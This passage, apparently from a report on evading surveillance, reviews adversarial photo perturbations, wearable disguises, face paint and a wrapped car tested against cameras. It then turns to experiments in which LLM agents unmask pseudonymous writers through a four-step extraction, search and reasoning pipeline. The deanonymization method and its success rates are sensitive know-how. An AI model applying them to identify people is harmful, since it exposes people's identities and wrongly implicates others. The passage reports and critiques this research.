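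To measure the effect, the researchers altered 1,000 portraits with two attacks and scored the same files twice, first as whole photographs and then after detection, alignment and cropping. An attack succeeded if the altered picture no longer matched its own original. The first, MI-FGSM, is a standard method from 2018. The second, their own, uses a network to decide how much each pixel may change and concentrates the changes on the face.

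The last column of the table gives the results on aligned crops when the attack itself also takes alignment into account.

| Recognizer | Attack | Whole photograph | Aligned crop | Aligned crop, with alignment in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four older ones (average) | Standard | 54.8% | 24.4% | 74.6% |
| Four older ones (average) | Researchers' own | 92.9% | 86.0% | 98.2% |
| ResNet-50 (newer) | Standard | 31.1% | 0.6% | 38.6% |
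| ResNet-50 (newer) | Researchers' own | 69.0% | 25.8% | 81.6% |
| MobileFaceNet (newer) | Standard | 58.9% | 5.9% | 62.2% |
| MobileFaceNet (newer) | Researchers' own | 91.3% | 73.1% | 97.5% |
| ResNet-100 (newer) | Standard | 32.6% | 0.7% | 42.0% |
| ResNet-100 (newer) | Researchers' own | 66.2% | 20.5% | 78.4% |

On the older recognizers, the standard attack's success rate fell from 54.8% to 24.3%, and that of the researchers' own attack fell from 92.9% to 86.0%. On the three newer recognizers, which no attack had used as surrogates, the standard attack's success rate fell by 90–98% of its original value, and that of the researchers' attack fell by 20–69%.

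The two attacks' results differ partly because one attack is stronger. It may change a pixel by up to 26 of the 255 brightness steps, while the standard attack may change it by only 16. Parlayıcı and colleagues disclose that the stronger attack is their own and that they came to examine the procedure because they had previously used it to test their attack on whole photographs. Their main finding doesn't depend on their own attack, since the standard one lost more. The exact size of that loss is less certain because one surrogate had received images with the wrong color scaling. When the researchers remade the attack with the correct scaling, the loss on the older recognizers fell from 56% to 36% of the original success, but on the newer ones it was still 71–93%.

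These percentages also depend on the strength of the perturbation. In a separate run, a very faint version of the standard attack succeeded on only 3.2% of whole photographs, so it had little to lose. A very strong one succeeded on 96.3% and still worked on most aligned crops. The loss was 2.7 points for the first and 5.2 for the second, but 22.2 at a strength in between. Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore also compare the similarity scores directly:

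$$\Delta\cos=\cos_{\text{whole}}-\cos_{\text{aligned}}.$$

Each term is the similarity between the altered picture and its original. A negative difference means that a deployed system would give the two a higher similarity score than the whole-photograph test does. The formula uses no threshold, and the difference stayed between −0.028 and −0.037 over the same range of strengths. In the main tests, it was also further below zero on the newer recognizers, at −0.239 for the standard attack, than on the older ones, at −0.109.

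### Why alignment undoes the perturbation

When Parlayıcı and colleagues added the steps of a deployed system one at a time, sampling the picture at different positions weakened the standard attack by 26.6 points, while cropping weakened it by only 4.7 and rotation by 1.5.

The test photographs were 256 pixels wide. Shrinking a whole photograph to 112 pixels samples it about every 2.3 pixels. A deployed system takes the same number of samples from a region about 199 pixels wide, so it samples every 1.8 pixels. The standard attack produces a fine-grained pattern with values chosen for the first set of positions. The deployed system reads different values at the second set, and their small effects on the score no longer add up.

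A coarser pattern depends less on exact positions. The researchers computed the standard attack's perturbation on a 64-by-64 grid and enlarged it to cover the photograph. Shifting the sampling positions by half a pixel then lowered the success rate by 1.2 points on average, compared with 30.0 for the normal version. But even without the shift, the coarse version was weaker, with a success rate of 42.9% compared with 59.3%. The researchers' own attack also has a coarse pattern, and its success rate falls mainly because the face reaches the network at a larger size.

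The researchers built alignment into the attack's computation. In each round, the attack worked on either the whole photograph or an aligned crop, chosen at random. It also shifted the landmarks slightly, because different detectors place them differently. This raised the attack's success rate on the newer recognizers by 24 to 58 percentage points. LowKey did much the same in 2021, but later methods dropped the approach. Even with these changes, the standard attack protected fewer than half of the pictures on two of the three newer recognizers.

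TIP-IM provided a good test of this explanation. It computes its perturbation on an aligned crop, so it should do worse on whole photographs. Parlayıcı and colleagues recorded that prediction before running the test, and TIP-IM's success rate was 17.8% on whole photographs and 42.9% on aligned crops. The usual test can therefore rank methods wrongly as well as exaggerate their success.

A rough crop, made with the detector's box, is a poor compromise between a whole photograph and an aligned crop. In one test on MobileFaceNet, the standard attack succeeded on 74.7% of whole photographs, 20.0% of aligned crops and 10.0% of rough crops.

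Results on commercial services were much closer to the aligned test than to the whole-photograph test. For about 100 photographs, the whole-photograph test predicted 72% success for the standard attack, but the attack achieved 13% on Face++ and 8% on Amazon's service at Amazon's documented match threshold. The test predicted 100% for the researchers' own attack, which achieved 62% and 18%. With alignment built in, the standard attack reached 57% on Face++ and 54% on Amazon's service, and the researchers' own reached 89% and 74%. The samples were small and used a single choice of surrogates, but the paired improvements were large on both services.

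### Four thresholds copied since 2021

Ten of the thirteen methods use the same four thresholds, one for each of the older recognizers: 0.167, 0.241, 0.409 and 0.302. Parlayıcı and colleagues traced them to code from July 2021 and found the same values, to six decimal places, in the code of seven later methods. None of the papers that accompany this code explains where the thresholds came from.

The original code labels its thresholds as giving a false positive rate of 1%. The actual rate is fairly close on aligned crops, at 0.8–2.0%, but it is 2.3–5.4% on whole photographs. Whole portraits of two strangers often share a background and framing, which makes their embeddings more alike, so the threshold for whole photographs should be higher.

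A threshold that is too low makes dodging look less successful than it is and impersonation look more successful. For the recognizer MobileFace, the copied threshold is 0.302, but the correct one for whole photographs is 0.402. An altered picture that scores 0.35 is therefore a match under the copied threshold but not under the correct one. If the picture was compared with the user's own photograph, the test wrongly records a failure to dodge, and if it was compared with a photograph of the person the user wants to impersonate, the test wrongly records a success.

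The copied thresholds made alignment look less damaging to dodging attacks than it was. With them, the standard attack's loss on the older recognizers would have been 19.3 points instead of 30.5. For impersonation, they roughly doubled the apparent success rate. In tests by Parlayıcı and colleagues, correcting the thresholds lowered AMT-GAN's success rate on whole photographs from 30.2% to 14.1% and DiffAM's from 31.6% to 14.7%. At the corrected thresholds, alignment caused no clear further loss for either method.

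DiffAM's rate was far below the 75.8% in its paper even before the correction. The published figure averages over five reference makeups, but the released code uses one by default. Trying all five raised the rate calculated by DiffAM's code from 33.8% to only 40.0%, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

DiffProtect's main figures are for impersonation, and its code also uses whole photographs and the copied thresholds, so the figures are probably too high. The size of the error is unknown because Parlayıcı and colleagues didn't rescore DiffProtect.

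### Cleaning the photographs

A company that suspects people of altering their photographs can clean every picture before computing its embedding, most simply by blurring it. Cherepanova and colleagues found that blurring made perturbations computed without blur ineffective, while LowKey's still worked. With blurring, the recognizer found the right person among the 50 closest matches as often as before, but ranked that person first less often.

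JPEG compression weakens fine perturbations much more than coarse ones. Parlayıcı and colleagues saved altered pictures as JPEG files and scored them as whole photographs. At quality 30, a strong compression, the success rate of their own coarse attack fell from 93.2% to 92.0%, while that of the finer standard attack fell from 55.9% to 28.7%. A website that compresses pictures to save space could therefore unintentionally remove about half of a fine perturbation's protection.

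Diffusion models can clean pictures more thoroughly. A method called DiffPure adds noise to a picture, which masks the perturbation, and then uses the model to remove all the noise. Liu and colleagues found that DiffPure weakened the older protection methods much more than DiffProtect. DiffProtect makes changes that look like part of a natural face, such as a slightly different expression or eye shape, so the model is unlikely to remove them. DiffProtect also had higher success rates than the other methods after blurring, compression and feature squeezing, which simplifies the values in a picture.

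However, none of these general-purpose cleaning methods was designed to counter DiffProtect. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of protective perturbations, finds that researchers have tested most of them only against fixed systems or opponents who adapt little. Protection most often fails against an opponent who knows the method and targets it. The retraining that defeated Fawkes and LowKey was such an attack, and DiffProtect's resistance to DiffPure is weak evidence that it would survive one.

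### From a file to a person in the street

In all these tests, the researchers can change any pixel of a picture before the face recognition software processes it, but a person in the street can't do that to a camera's picture. Altered photographs protect that person only if the system compares the camera's picture with one of them, as it might if a company had collected its photographs from social media. They make no difference if the system uses a custody or passport photograph instead.

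The tests also leave out much of what happens in a real search. Parlayıcı and colleagues compared altered pictures with at most nine other photographs of the same person, and didn't search for that person among many others. Most of the test pictures are portraits or press photographs of celebrities. A system could fail to match a blurred or badly lit frame from a street camera even if no photograph had been altered, so laboratory results may underestimate how often people escape recognition, and they can't show how much of that would be due to the alterations.

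Changing what the camera sees requires a physical disguise, such as a printed pattern, that works at different distances and angles and in different light. Cherepanova and colleagues chose to alter image files instead, partly because that is much easier. Researchers had previously made physical patterns that fooled realistic systems, but the patterns didn't work consistently across settings.

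## Trials of disguises, clothing and car wraps in front of cameras

Trials with real people and cars measure how much of its effect a computed pattern keeps when cloth folds, paint smudges or a camera points down from a ceiling. Most have used few participants and freely available software instead of the systems police buy.

### Early patterns and makeup

In 2016, researchers from two American universities beat face recognition systems with printed eyeglass frames, according to Computerworld. Other researchers targeted person detectors, which find people in a picture without identifying them. One team's printed patch hid people from a detector but didn't work well on detectors with a different design.

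Xu et al. put a pattern on a T-shirt and modeled how the cloth deforms as the wearer moves. The shirt evaded the detector YOLOv2 74% of the time in digital tests and 57% of the time in physical ones. An earlier patch printed on a T-shirt succeeded 18% of the time. Hu et al. (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, warn that such prints can become much less effective when the camera's angle changes. Two Six Technologies' *Physical adversarial attacks vs the sim to real gap* describes two designs that failed on a real person because the simulation didn't account for how objects wrap, bend and cast shadows on a body.

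Makeup seemed to do better. Guetta and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University used a computer to design natural-looking makeup and tested it in 2021 with a two-camera system. According to Communications of the ACM, the system identified the wearer in 47.57% of frames without makeup, 33.73% with random makeup and 1.22% with the computer-designed makeup. The test wasn't very demanding, since the system missed a bare face in more than half of the frames. Even at 1.22%, it would correctly identify a person about once in every 100 frames on average, which may be enough for a live system.

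### From 120 ideas to seven disguises

Most of those trials tested one kind of object, but Petrelli and colleagues compared many. They asked six product designers, who weren't trying to exploit any known weakness of the software, to imagine something wearable that would prevent recognition. A two-hour workshop produced 120 ideas, which the researchers merged and cut to 50. In spring 2021 they made rough versions of most of these and tested them on themselves in front of ordinary cameras.

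Nineteen disguises worked against every combination of camera and recognizer. All the successful ones hid the eyes and the bridge of the nose. Masks and prosthetics that left this area visible failed. Most of the makeup also failed, possibly because it emphasizes facial features.

From the nineteen, the researchers developed seven disguises for volunteers:

- three snoods (tubes of thin fabric pulled up over the face) with different prints
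- a pair of safety goggles
- glasses that shone light toward the camera
- a "halo hat" that lit the face from its brim
- a "rainbow hat" that cast moving colored light on the face

For comfort, they replaced the original light systems of the glasses and the rainbow hat with weaker ones. They later called this a mistake.

In the first trial, 14 white participants walked through a hall with a camera high in one corner, along a corridor with a camera above the door, and up to a camera at face height, as at a passport gate. At the gate, both recognizers identified everyone who wore no disguise and stayed above 70% with most of the disguises. In the hall, only one recognizer exceeded 70%, and only for people wearing no disguise or the halo hat with its light off. The corridor results were almost as poor, although that recognizer also exceeded 70% for one of the snoods. Steep angles and uneven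 light thus made the disguises much more effective.

### Results by disguise, recognizer and ethnicity

The second trial used only the gate, where recognition is easiest. Its 39 participants were 22 white people, nine people from India and eight from Nigeria. Each participant walked toward the camera without a disguise and then in each of the seven disguises, with the three light-emitting ones both on and off. The software compared two frames per second with a single portrait of each participant and chose the name it matched in the most frames. The researchers tried 54 combinations of recognizer, face detector and distance measure in July 2023. In January 2024 they ran the same videos through newer recognizers. They also tested one of these, QMagFace, with about 3,000 faces in the database.

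The table gives the percentage of participants whom the software identified correctly, in the order white / Indian / Nigerian. The first two columns of results show the configuration that did best for each disguise and group, while the last shows a single configuration of QMagFace.

| Disguise | 2023, 39 faces | 2024, 39 faces | QMagFace, about 3,000 faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 89 / 88 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 95 / 100 / 88 |
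| Rainbow hat, on | 68 / 89 / 75 | 76 / 100 / 88 | 65 / 100 / 75 |
| Glasses, on | 59 / 89 / 62 | 73 / 100 / 88 | 57 / 100 / 75 |
| Halo hat, on | 55 / 78 / 75 | 45 / 100 / 88 | 24 / 89 / 75 |
| Snood with crosses | 48 / 56 / 50 | 95 / 100 / 100 | 68 / 75 / 75 |
| Goggles | 40 / 44 / 43 | 68 / 89 / 38 | 24 / 11 / 12 |
| Snood with blobs | 33 / 33 / 25 | 90 / 89 / 50 | 30 / 75 / 38 |
| Snood with lines | 18 / 33 / 25 | 76 / 100 / 62 | 20 / 75 / 12 |

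In 2023 the snoods and goggles reduced recognition to roughly half or less in every group. These figures favor the software, because a real operator has to pick one configuration in advance, and quite a few configurations recognized nobody in a snood.

The recognizers tested in 2024 overcame most of the snoods. The snood with lines hid 82% of white participants in 2023 but only 24% in 2024. Petrelli and colleagues credit the design of QMagFace, which takes account of image quality and copes better with turned or partly hidden faces. They began testing in 2021, but that year's mock-ups were different objects, so the measured improvement is between the 2023 and 2024 rounds. Part of that gain came from choosing better software rather than from a year of progress, since one of the three newer recognizers, ElasticFace, dates from 2022.

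Much of the gain disappeared with the larger database. Database size made little difference for undisguised faces, but QMagFace recognized only 11–24% of people in goggles. A strip of visible face can be enough to pick out one person among 39, but among 3,000 a stranger will often match it better. Police databases are far larger still, so the last column is the most relevant to a search of custody photographs. A search of a short watchlist would be closer to the middle column.

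The groups are too small for firm conclusions about ethnicity. One person changes the Nigerian group's recognition rate by 12.5 percentage points, and the order of the groups changed between rounds. The figures do suggest that the halo hat worked much better on white participants, perhaps because bright light washed out the nose and the outline of the face. Petrelli and colleagues also conclude that the hat made Black participants easier to recognize by lighting up their features, but their figures don't show this. In 2023 the best configurations recognized seven of the eight Nigerian participants with the light off and six with it on.

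Individuals also differed in how hard they were to identify. By the researchers' measure, the hardest white participant was eight times as difficult as the easiest, and the videos showed no obvious reason. A wearer can therefore learn little about their own chances of being identified from an average success rate.

A disguise can also lead the software to identify the wearer as someone else. The most common wrong match for white participants was one man from India, whom the software named 55 times when they wore no disguise and about 950 times when they did. There were ten times as many disguised videos, so the rate of this error rose by about 70%. In a police search, such an error would harm the man whose name came up.

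The voting rule may make the disguises seem more effective than they are, since a live system could raise an alert after a single good frame. Petrelli and colleagues also used only free software, because they had promised participants that no company would receive their videos. They acknowledge that commercial systems perform better.

### Why published results may not carry over

Earlier papers reported success with makeup, a face projected onto the wearer's face, and a mask printed with a nose and mouth, but similar disguises failed in laboratory tests by Petrelli and colleagues. They infer that the earlier versions worked because a computer had optimized the patterns against a recognizer, not because of the makeup or mask used to display them.

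Petrelli and colleagues also doubt that the success rates reported for computed patterns hold in live use. Researchers usually add the pattern digitally to a front-facing photograph of a seated person, so the success rate doesn't reflect how a walking person turns, passes through shadows and appears at an angle. The argument is plausible, but Petrelli and colleagues tested no computed patterns themselves, so they can't say how much less effective one would be. Undisguised faces were also harder to recognize in the hall and corridor, so live conditions can weaken the recognizer as well as the pattern.

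### Face paint on a screen and on skin

In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues tested the same computed face-paint patterns in simulation and on people. The patterns used simple geometric shapes that anyone could paint by hand, so the computer adjusted only the shapes' colors, widths and angles, whereas a perturbation for a photograph adjusts tens of thousands of pixel values. The researchers optimized the patterns to lower the similarity scores of many faces at once, so that users wouldn't need one computed for their own face. In simulation, slight alterations to a pattern, like those caused by painting errors, changed the accuracy of most recognizers by less than one percentage point.

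For the realistic simulation, the researchers used ChatGPT's image generator to add the patterns to 92 photographs of 32 people from a public collection. They then painted three patterns on the faces of 20 volunteers of varied ethnicity. One pattern was random, one was computed with a restricted choice of colors, and one was the best of all those computed. They photographed the volunteers with and without the paint, in five poses and at two distances, for a total of 1,120 photographs. They used ten recognizers to check whether photographs showed the same person. The percentages below are averages over the ten.

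| Paint | Correct in simulation | Correct on real faces |
|---|---|---|
| Random pattern | 88.0% | 94.9% |
| Computed, restricted colors | 69.3% | 82.8% |
| Computed, best overall | 26.2% | 80.2% |

Without paint, the recognizers averaged 99.5% accuracy on the volunteers, so the best pattern caused errors in about three-quarters of cases on a screen and one-fifth on skin. It was still the most effective pattern on skin, but its lead over the other computed pattern shrank from 43 percentage points to less than three.

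Recognizers varied widely around the average. Two versions of FaceNet, an older design, recognized volunteers wearing the best pattern only 49% and 55% of the time, while the three transformers, a newer type of network, did so 91–94% of the time. Borsukiewicz and colleagues say the simulation generally ranked both patterns and recognizers correctly, but there were big exceptions among the recognizers. In simulation, the best pattern seemed especially effective against two networks, which scored 12% and 17%, but on real faces they scored 95% and 97%, the highest of the ten.

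Part of the gap probably comes from the photographs. The simulation started from pictures of public figures taken on different occasions. The volunteers had all their pictures taken on one day, in steady light, and the researchers set the recognizers' thresholds using the pictures without paint. Two such photographs of a person are already very similar, so the paint has to lower the score a lot before the match fails. The measurements fit this explanation because the paint moved typical scores noticeably toward the threshold, but often not past it.

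A poorer photograph or a stricter threshold might therefore turn more of these near misses into failures. Several volunteers couldn't unlock their phones with Face ID while painted, and Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that Apple's threshold is strict enough for the paint to work. However, Face ID also uses infrared light and depth, so this isn't good evidence that the paint would work against street cameras. The researchers write that the paint is meant to make mass surveillance more expensive. They don't offer it as a way to stay anonymous, and they say that covering the face would usually be simpler and more effective.

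### A wrapped Toyota and a license-plate reader

A license-plate reader can fail to detect a passing vehicle, or it can detect the vehicle but fail to read the plate. If only the reading fails, the system still has a picture of the car. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* reports that Flock also claims to recognize cars by their appearance, including make, color, decals, roof racks and damage. Jordan's adversarial noise for plates, which he has shown as a clear sticker that people can read through, targets the reading and would leave those details visible. Laws against obscuring plates may also apply to it. If detection fails, the software has no vehicle to describe and may never search for a plate.

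Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional in Kansas City, set out to defeat detection software with a project called noRecognition, which he describes in TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026). He spent a year building a model that generates a pattern, tests it on detection software and changes it if the software still finds the object. He says he has run about 31 million tests, and that the model's patterns can defeat all 11 open-source detectors he tried. Some of these, he says, are used in systems associated with Flock, the body-camera maker Axon and the face-search company Clearview AI. An open-source detector is only one part of such a system, so the real test was a drive past a working camera.

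At the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas in August 2026, Swearingen and the car channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of his patterns and drove it past a Flock camera. "We proved it was effective," he said afterward. According to him, the camera recorded the Toyota but the software didn't classify it as a car. Carscoops pointed out that this was a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released its video.

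Donut Media later published tests with less impressive results. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock’s Cameras* reports that the camera's software was over 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. Swearingen says the camera doesn't save a photograph when this confidence is below 75%. The camera still detected the car when its whole body was wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. It stopped triggering only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view. Carscoops explains that Flock's cameras use features such as a car's wheels and heat, as well as its general shape.

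The tests support only the claim that a wrap over both the body and the windows can sometimes prevent one make of camera from triggering. They involved one car, and the reports give no success rate over repeated passes. The 75% figure comes from Swearingen, not Flock. The pattern attacks software, so, as Bitdefender notes, a person watching the video would still see a car. If an operator keeps continuous footage, a better detector could find the Toyota in it later.

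Flock doesn't appear to have responded publicly to Swearingen's tests. Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, has commented on vandalism of its cameras, saying that critics should take their concerns to their city council, according to OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026).

### Adversarial clothing for sale

Swearingen is also selling his patterns as clothing. By the end of August 2026, his crowdfunding campaign had raised more than $130,000, according to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*. The episode's notes distinguish person detection from face recognition. A face recognizer compares only the cropped face, so a pattern on the chest doesn't affect the comparison. The shirt might still help if the system looks for faces only where it has already detected a person. If the system searches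 the whole picture for faces, the shirt has no obvious way to prevent a match.

Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* reports that the Italian label Cap_able said its garments made wearers invisible to facial recognition, while the facial recognition company NtechLab said its technology worked anyway. Both companies had something to sell, and their claims aren't test results. Tom's Guide's *This Hacker Fools License Plate Readers with Fashion* describes Kate Rose's clothing line, which has prints that look like license plates and are supposed to confuse plate readers. Even if the cameras do read the prints, that adds false records and doesn't hide the wearer's own car.

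Independent tests of these products are hard to find. Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns offline so that camera operators can't train on them, according to Fast Company Middle East (2026), and Tsui (2026) writes in *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* that he publishes little about how they work. Secrecy may protect patterns that nobody has worn yet, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them. It ends when the garment goes on sale, because a camera company can buy one too. John Magee, a computer scientist at Clark University, told Communications of the ACM that developers can train a system on examples of such camouflage until it recognizes them. A company can then update all its cameras at once, and customers have to replace their clothing to evade them again.

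The security writer Bruce Schneier fears that adversarial clothing is mostly "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. His main worry is that people will rely on the clothes when it matters. He writes that "without serious testing, there is no reason to trust the technology" (*Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, 2026), and that even a tested design might fail against the next version of the software. Face paint had different results in simulations and real trials, and later reports about the Toyota differed from the first, which suggests that he is right to ask for tests.

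A designer whom Schneier quotes makes a fairly modest claim, that the patterns confuse algorithms and make it "way harder to pin you down". Bell, in the same passage, agrees that nobody has properly tested these products but defends them as a visible sign of resistance. This is a reasonable defense of the clothes as protest, which doesn't require them to fool anything, but it doesn't justify selling them as protection.

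Ordinary accessories, at least, have had some independent testing. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison generated photographs of the same faces with and without items such as hats and makeup, and tried them on four open-source and two commercial recognizers. According to their paper, *Keep the beard*, Amazon's system could recognize people in sunglasses, except for East Asian people, and almost all the other systems did worse. The test used generated pictures rather than people walking past a camera, but the results fit the finding by Petrelli and colleagues that hiding the eyes matters most.

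### Disguises that people notice

A pattern works by disrupting the features that a detector learned in training. A human guard relies on other cues, and a loud print or painted face is unusual enough to attract a second look. Erik Learned-Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts, told Communications of the ACM that makeup that makes someone look "like a mime artist" won't help them be inconspicuous. Carscoops similarly notes that the Yaris would be easy to pick out from a million other cars.

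A disguise can also identify its wearer. If only one person in a district wears a certain pattern, an operator can link sightings of it from two cameras without seeing a face. Some police software already tracks people by clothing and build. This would be less of a problem if thousands of people wore the same design, but a popular design would also give developers more reason to train their systems to defeat it. Learned-Miller adds that face recognition is only one source of information, and that makeup doesn't affect others, such as phone and credit-card records.

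How much attention a disguise attracts depends on the setting. Petrelli and colleagues included goggles because they imagined someone dressed as a maintenance worker could wear them in the street unnoticed. Borsukiewicz and colleagues have protests and parades in mind, where painted faces are less surprising. Neither team measured how bystanders or guards reacted.

*Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shirt that looks like an ordinary black T-shirt until built-in heaters reveal a hidden pattern. The wearer is conspicuous only while the pattern is showing, but has to know where the cameras are and switch on the heaters before reaching them.

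## Experiments in which language models identify anonymous writers

People who write under a pseudonym may still mention a job, a city, a school or a taste in films in their posts. Anyone who combines enough of these details can work out who the writer is. Until recently, that took either structured data or hours of an investigator's time. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of this work from ordinary text. How often they succeed depends heavily on how much the writer has revealed, and the most striking results come from experiments on people who had revealed a lot.

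### The Netflix Prize attack

Netflix once published its customers' film ratings, without their names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. In 2008 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that a handful of ratings could link such a record to a public profile on the film site IMDb. Their method compares the anonymous record with every candidate and gives more weight to rare films, because two people who both rated an obscure film are more likely to be the same person than two who both rated a blockbuster. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, adapt the method to other kinds of facts with the score

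$$S=\frac{W(\text{facts in both records})}{W(\text{facts in either record})},$$

where $W$ adds up the weights of the facts. A fact that $n$ people share has the weight $1/\log(1+n)$, so rare facts count for more. They accept the best match only if it scores clearly higher than the second best.

The formula works on ratings because every record lists the same kinds of facts in the same form. Forum posts don't, so someone had to decide which facts mattered and extract them before anyone could apply the formula.

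Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, reran the Netflix attack with agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a web browser or write and run code. These agents had no web access, only plain instructions and the ratings of 1,000 users. They had to find a person from a few of that person's ratings, with some of the stars and dates altered. With eight ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 found 99.0% of people and the original method found up to 98.8%. With two, GPT-5 found 79.2%, the original method found 56.0–60.2%, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 found 53.3%. So on structured data, the main change is that nobody has to design the attack.

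### Four steps from posts to a match

Lermen and colleagues first tested an agent that could search the web. Their subjects were 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers already knew their real names. The researchers used a language model to summarize each user's posts and remove names, links and other direct identifiers, then asked the agent to identify the user. They report that it correctly identified 226 people (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

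It is hard to tell how much of this success came from the model and how much from the search engine. The researchers therefore also built a larger system that works on a fixed set of candidates in four steps:

1. A language model extracts identifying details from a person's posts and writes a short profile.
2. The system converts the profile to an embedding and searches for the candidates with the closest embeddings.
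3. A language model reasons over the closest candidates, and picks the likeliest one or none. In some tests a stronger model then checks the choice.
4. The system calibrates its confidence by scoring each proposed match, so that the attacker can set a threshold and discard doubtful ones.

In the main test, the system searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles. For comparison, the researchers ran the Netflix-style method on 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages.

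| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix-style matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Embedding search and reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The reasoning step helped most when the attacker could tolerate few errors. Comparing embeddings finds profiles that are broadly alike, which is enough to produce a shortlist, but it often doesn't rank the right person first. A model that reads both profiles can detect that two otherwise similar engineers studied in different cities. It also gives a more useful estimate of its confidence. Letting this model reason for longer raised recall from 36.0% to 45.1% at 99% precision, but made no real difference at 90% precision.

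The 45.1% figure is imprecise. It corresponds to about 445 correct matches, and 99% precision allows only about four wrong ones, so a few more or fewer errors can change it a lot. In their analysis of how results change with the number of candidates, Lermen and colleagues report 33.0% for the same 89,000 accounts at the same precision.

### Less to go on, more candidates, fewer true matches

The system did much worse when it had only film opinions. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who had posted both in the site's largest film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones. They treated each user's posts in the largest forum and in the smaller ones as two separate accounts, and extracted only the films, ratings and dates. At 99% precision, the system linked 2.8% of the pairs. For nearly half of the users, the two accounts had only one film in common. At 90% precision, the system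 linked 3.1% of those pairs, compared with 48.1% of the pairs with ten or more films in common.

Reddit users were easier to link in another test, in which the researchers used everything the users' comments revealed. They split each user's comment history into an earlier and a later part, at least a year apart. At 99% precision, the system correctly matched the two parts for about a third of 5,000 users, from among 10,000 candidates. Someone who abandons an account and starts a new one may therefore still be recognizable, although two parts of one account's history are probably more alike than two accounts that someone is trying to keep separate.

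Adding candidates reduced recall fairly slowly. At 90% precision, the LinkedIn test found 68.3% of people among 1,000 Hacker News accounts and 55.2% among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues fit the line

$$\text{recall}\approx 98.35-8.88\,\log_{10}N,$$

with recall in percent and $N$ candidates, so each tenfold increase costs about nine percentage points. Extending the line gives 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million. No test went beyond 89,000, and the researchers themselves call a similar projection for Reddit coarse.

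All these tests guaranteed that the person was somewhere among the candidates. An employer who searches for employees' secret accounts has no such guarantee, because most employees may not have one. Precision then follows from the recall $r$, the false positive rate $f$ and the base rate $b$ as before, with an extra term for $m$, the rate of wrong guesses when a match exists:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{br}{br+bm+(1-b)f}.$$

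Lermen and colleagues report that recall stayed at 9% or more at 90% precision even if only one search in 10,000 had a match. They conclude that the attack works even when matches are extremely rare. But those figures require a false-positive rate $f$ of no more than about one in a million, and the experiment included only 5,000 searches without a match. Even if none of those produced a false positive, the true rate could be 0.06%, which would lower precision to about 1.5%. So the experiment doesn't show that most of the names returned would be correct when matches are that rare.

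### Would this work on ordinary users?

The Hacker News subjects had chosen to link their accounts to their real names. They had little reason to hold back details about their work or lives, and removing the names afterwards doesn't make their posts resemble those of someone trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues accept that this probably inflates recall, but argue that it shouldn't affect false positives, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often about an average profile than about these.

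That is plausible, but precision could fall even if it is true. The agent made 226 correct identifications and 25 wrong ones. If it correctly identified only a tenth as many people in a more careful group and made the same number of wrong guesses, fewer than half of its identifications would be correct. The attacker could raise the threshold, but would then find even fewer people.

Two small tests on Reddit users gave different results. Among 36 people who had posted their LinkedIn pages in a careers forum, the agent correctly identified nine and misidentified one, a precision of 90% and a recall of 25%. Among 25 academics, it correctly identified 13 and misidentified five, a precision of 72% and a recall of 52%.

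Better evidence comes from people who expected anonymity. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the 33 who had discussed their past research. They checked the matches by hand, since nobody had published the true identities, and judged that the agent had correctly identified nine people, or 27% of those they tried and 7% of all the scientists interviewed. It named two people wrongly, and for the rest it refused or gave no name.

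Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tried to identify the interviewees in all 1,250 interviews in the same collection, most of them with people in other occupations, and found 43 matches that they could verify, or 3.4%. There may be other correct matches that they couldn't verify, and a larger model might find more, since they used a fairly small one, GPT-5.4-mini, for at least part of the work. Scientists publish papers about the projects they describe in interviews, which an agent can find, but many other workers leave no such record.

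To measure success against known answers, Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews based on the public web pages of real people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit. The five best configurations of models identified the subjects of 47.0–48.3% of the interviews. Wen and Li deliberately chose people with a public presence, so that rate isn't an estimate for the general population. The difference between it and 3.4% gives some idea of how much the choice of subjects can affect the results.

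The artificial interviews helped show how the models arrive at a name. Three open-weight models identified 15–28% of people without web search, from what they had learned in training. For agents that could search, the hard part was finding the right page. Once the person's name appeared in a search result, the agents identified them 91.2% of the time. When they still failed, they usually named someone else, who might then be blamed for something they didn't write.

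Lermen and colleagues conclude that practical obscurity no longer protects pseudonymous users. The experiments support this well for people who discuss their careers in detail under a lasting username. The film results suggest that, for now, an attacker would usually fail to identify someone who posts occasionally and says little about themselves. But posts accumulate, and a better model can search them later, as with stored photographs.

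### Guessing personal attributes

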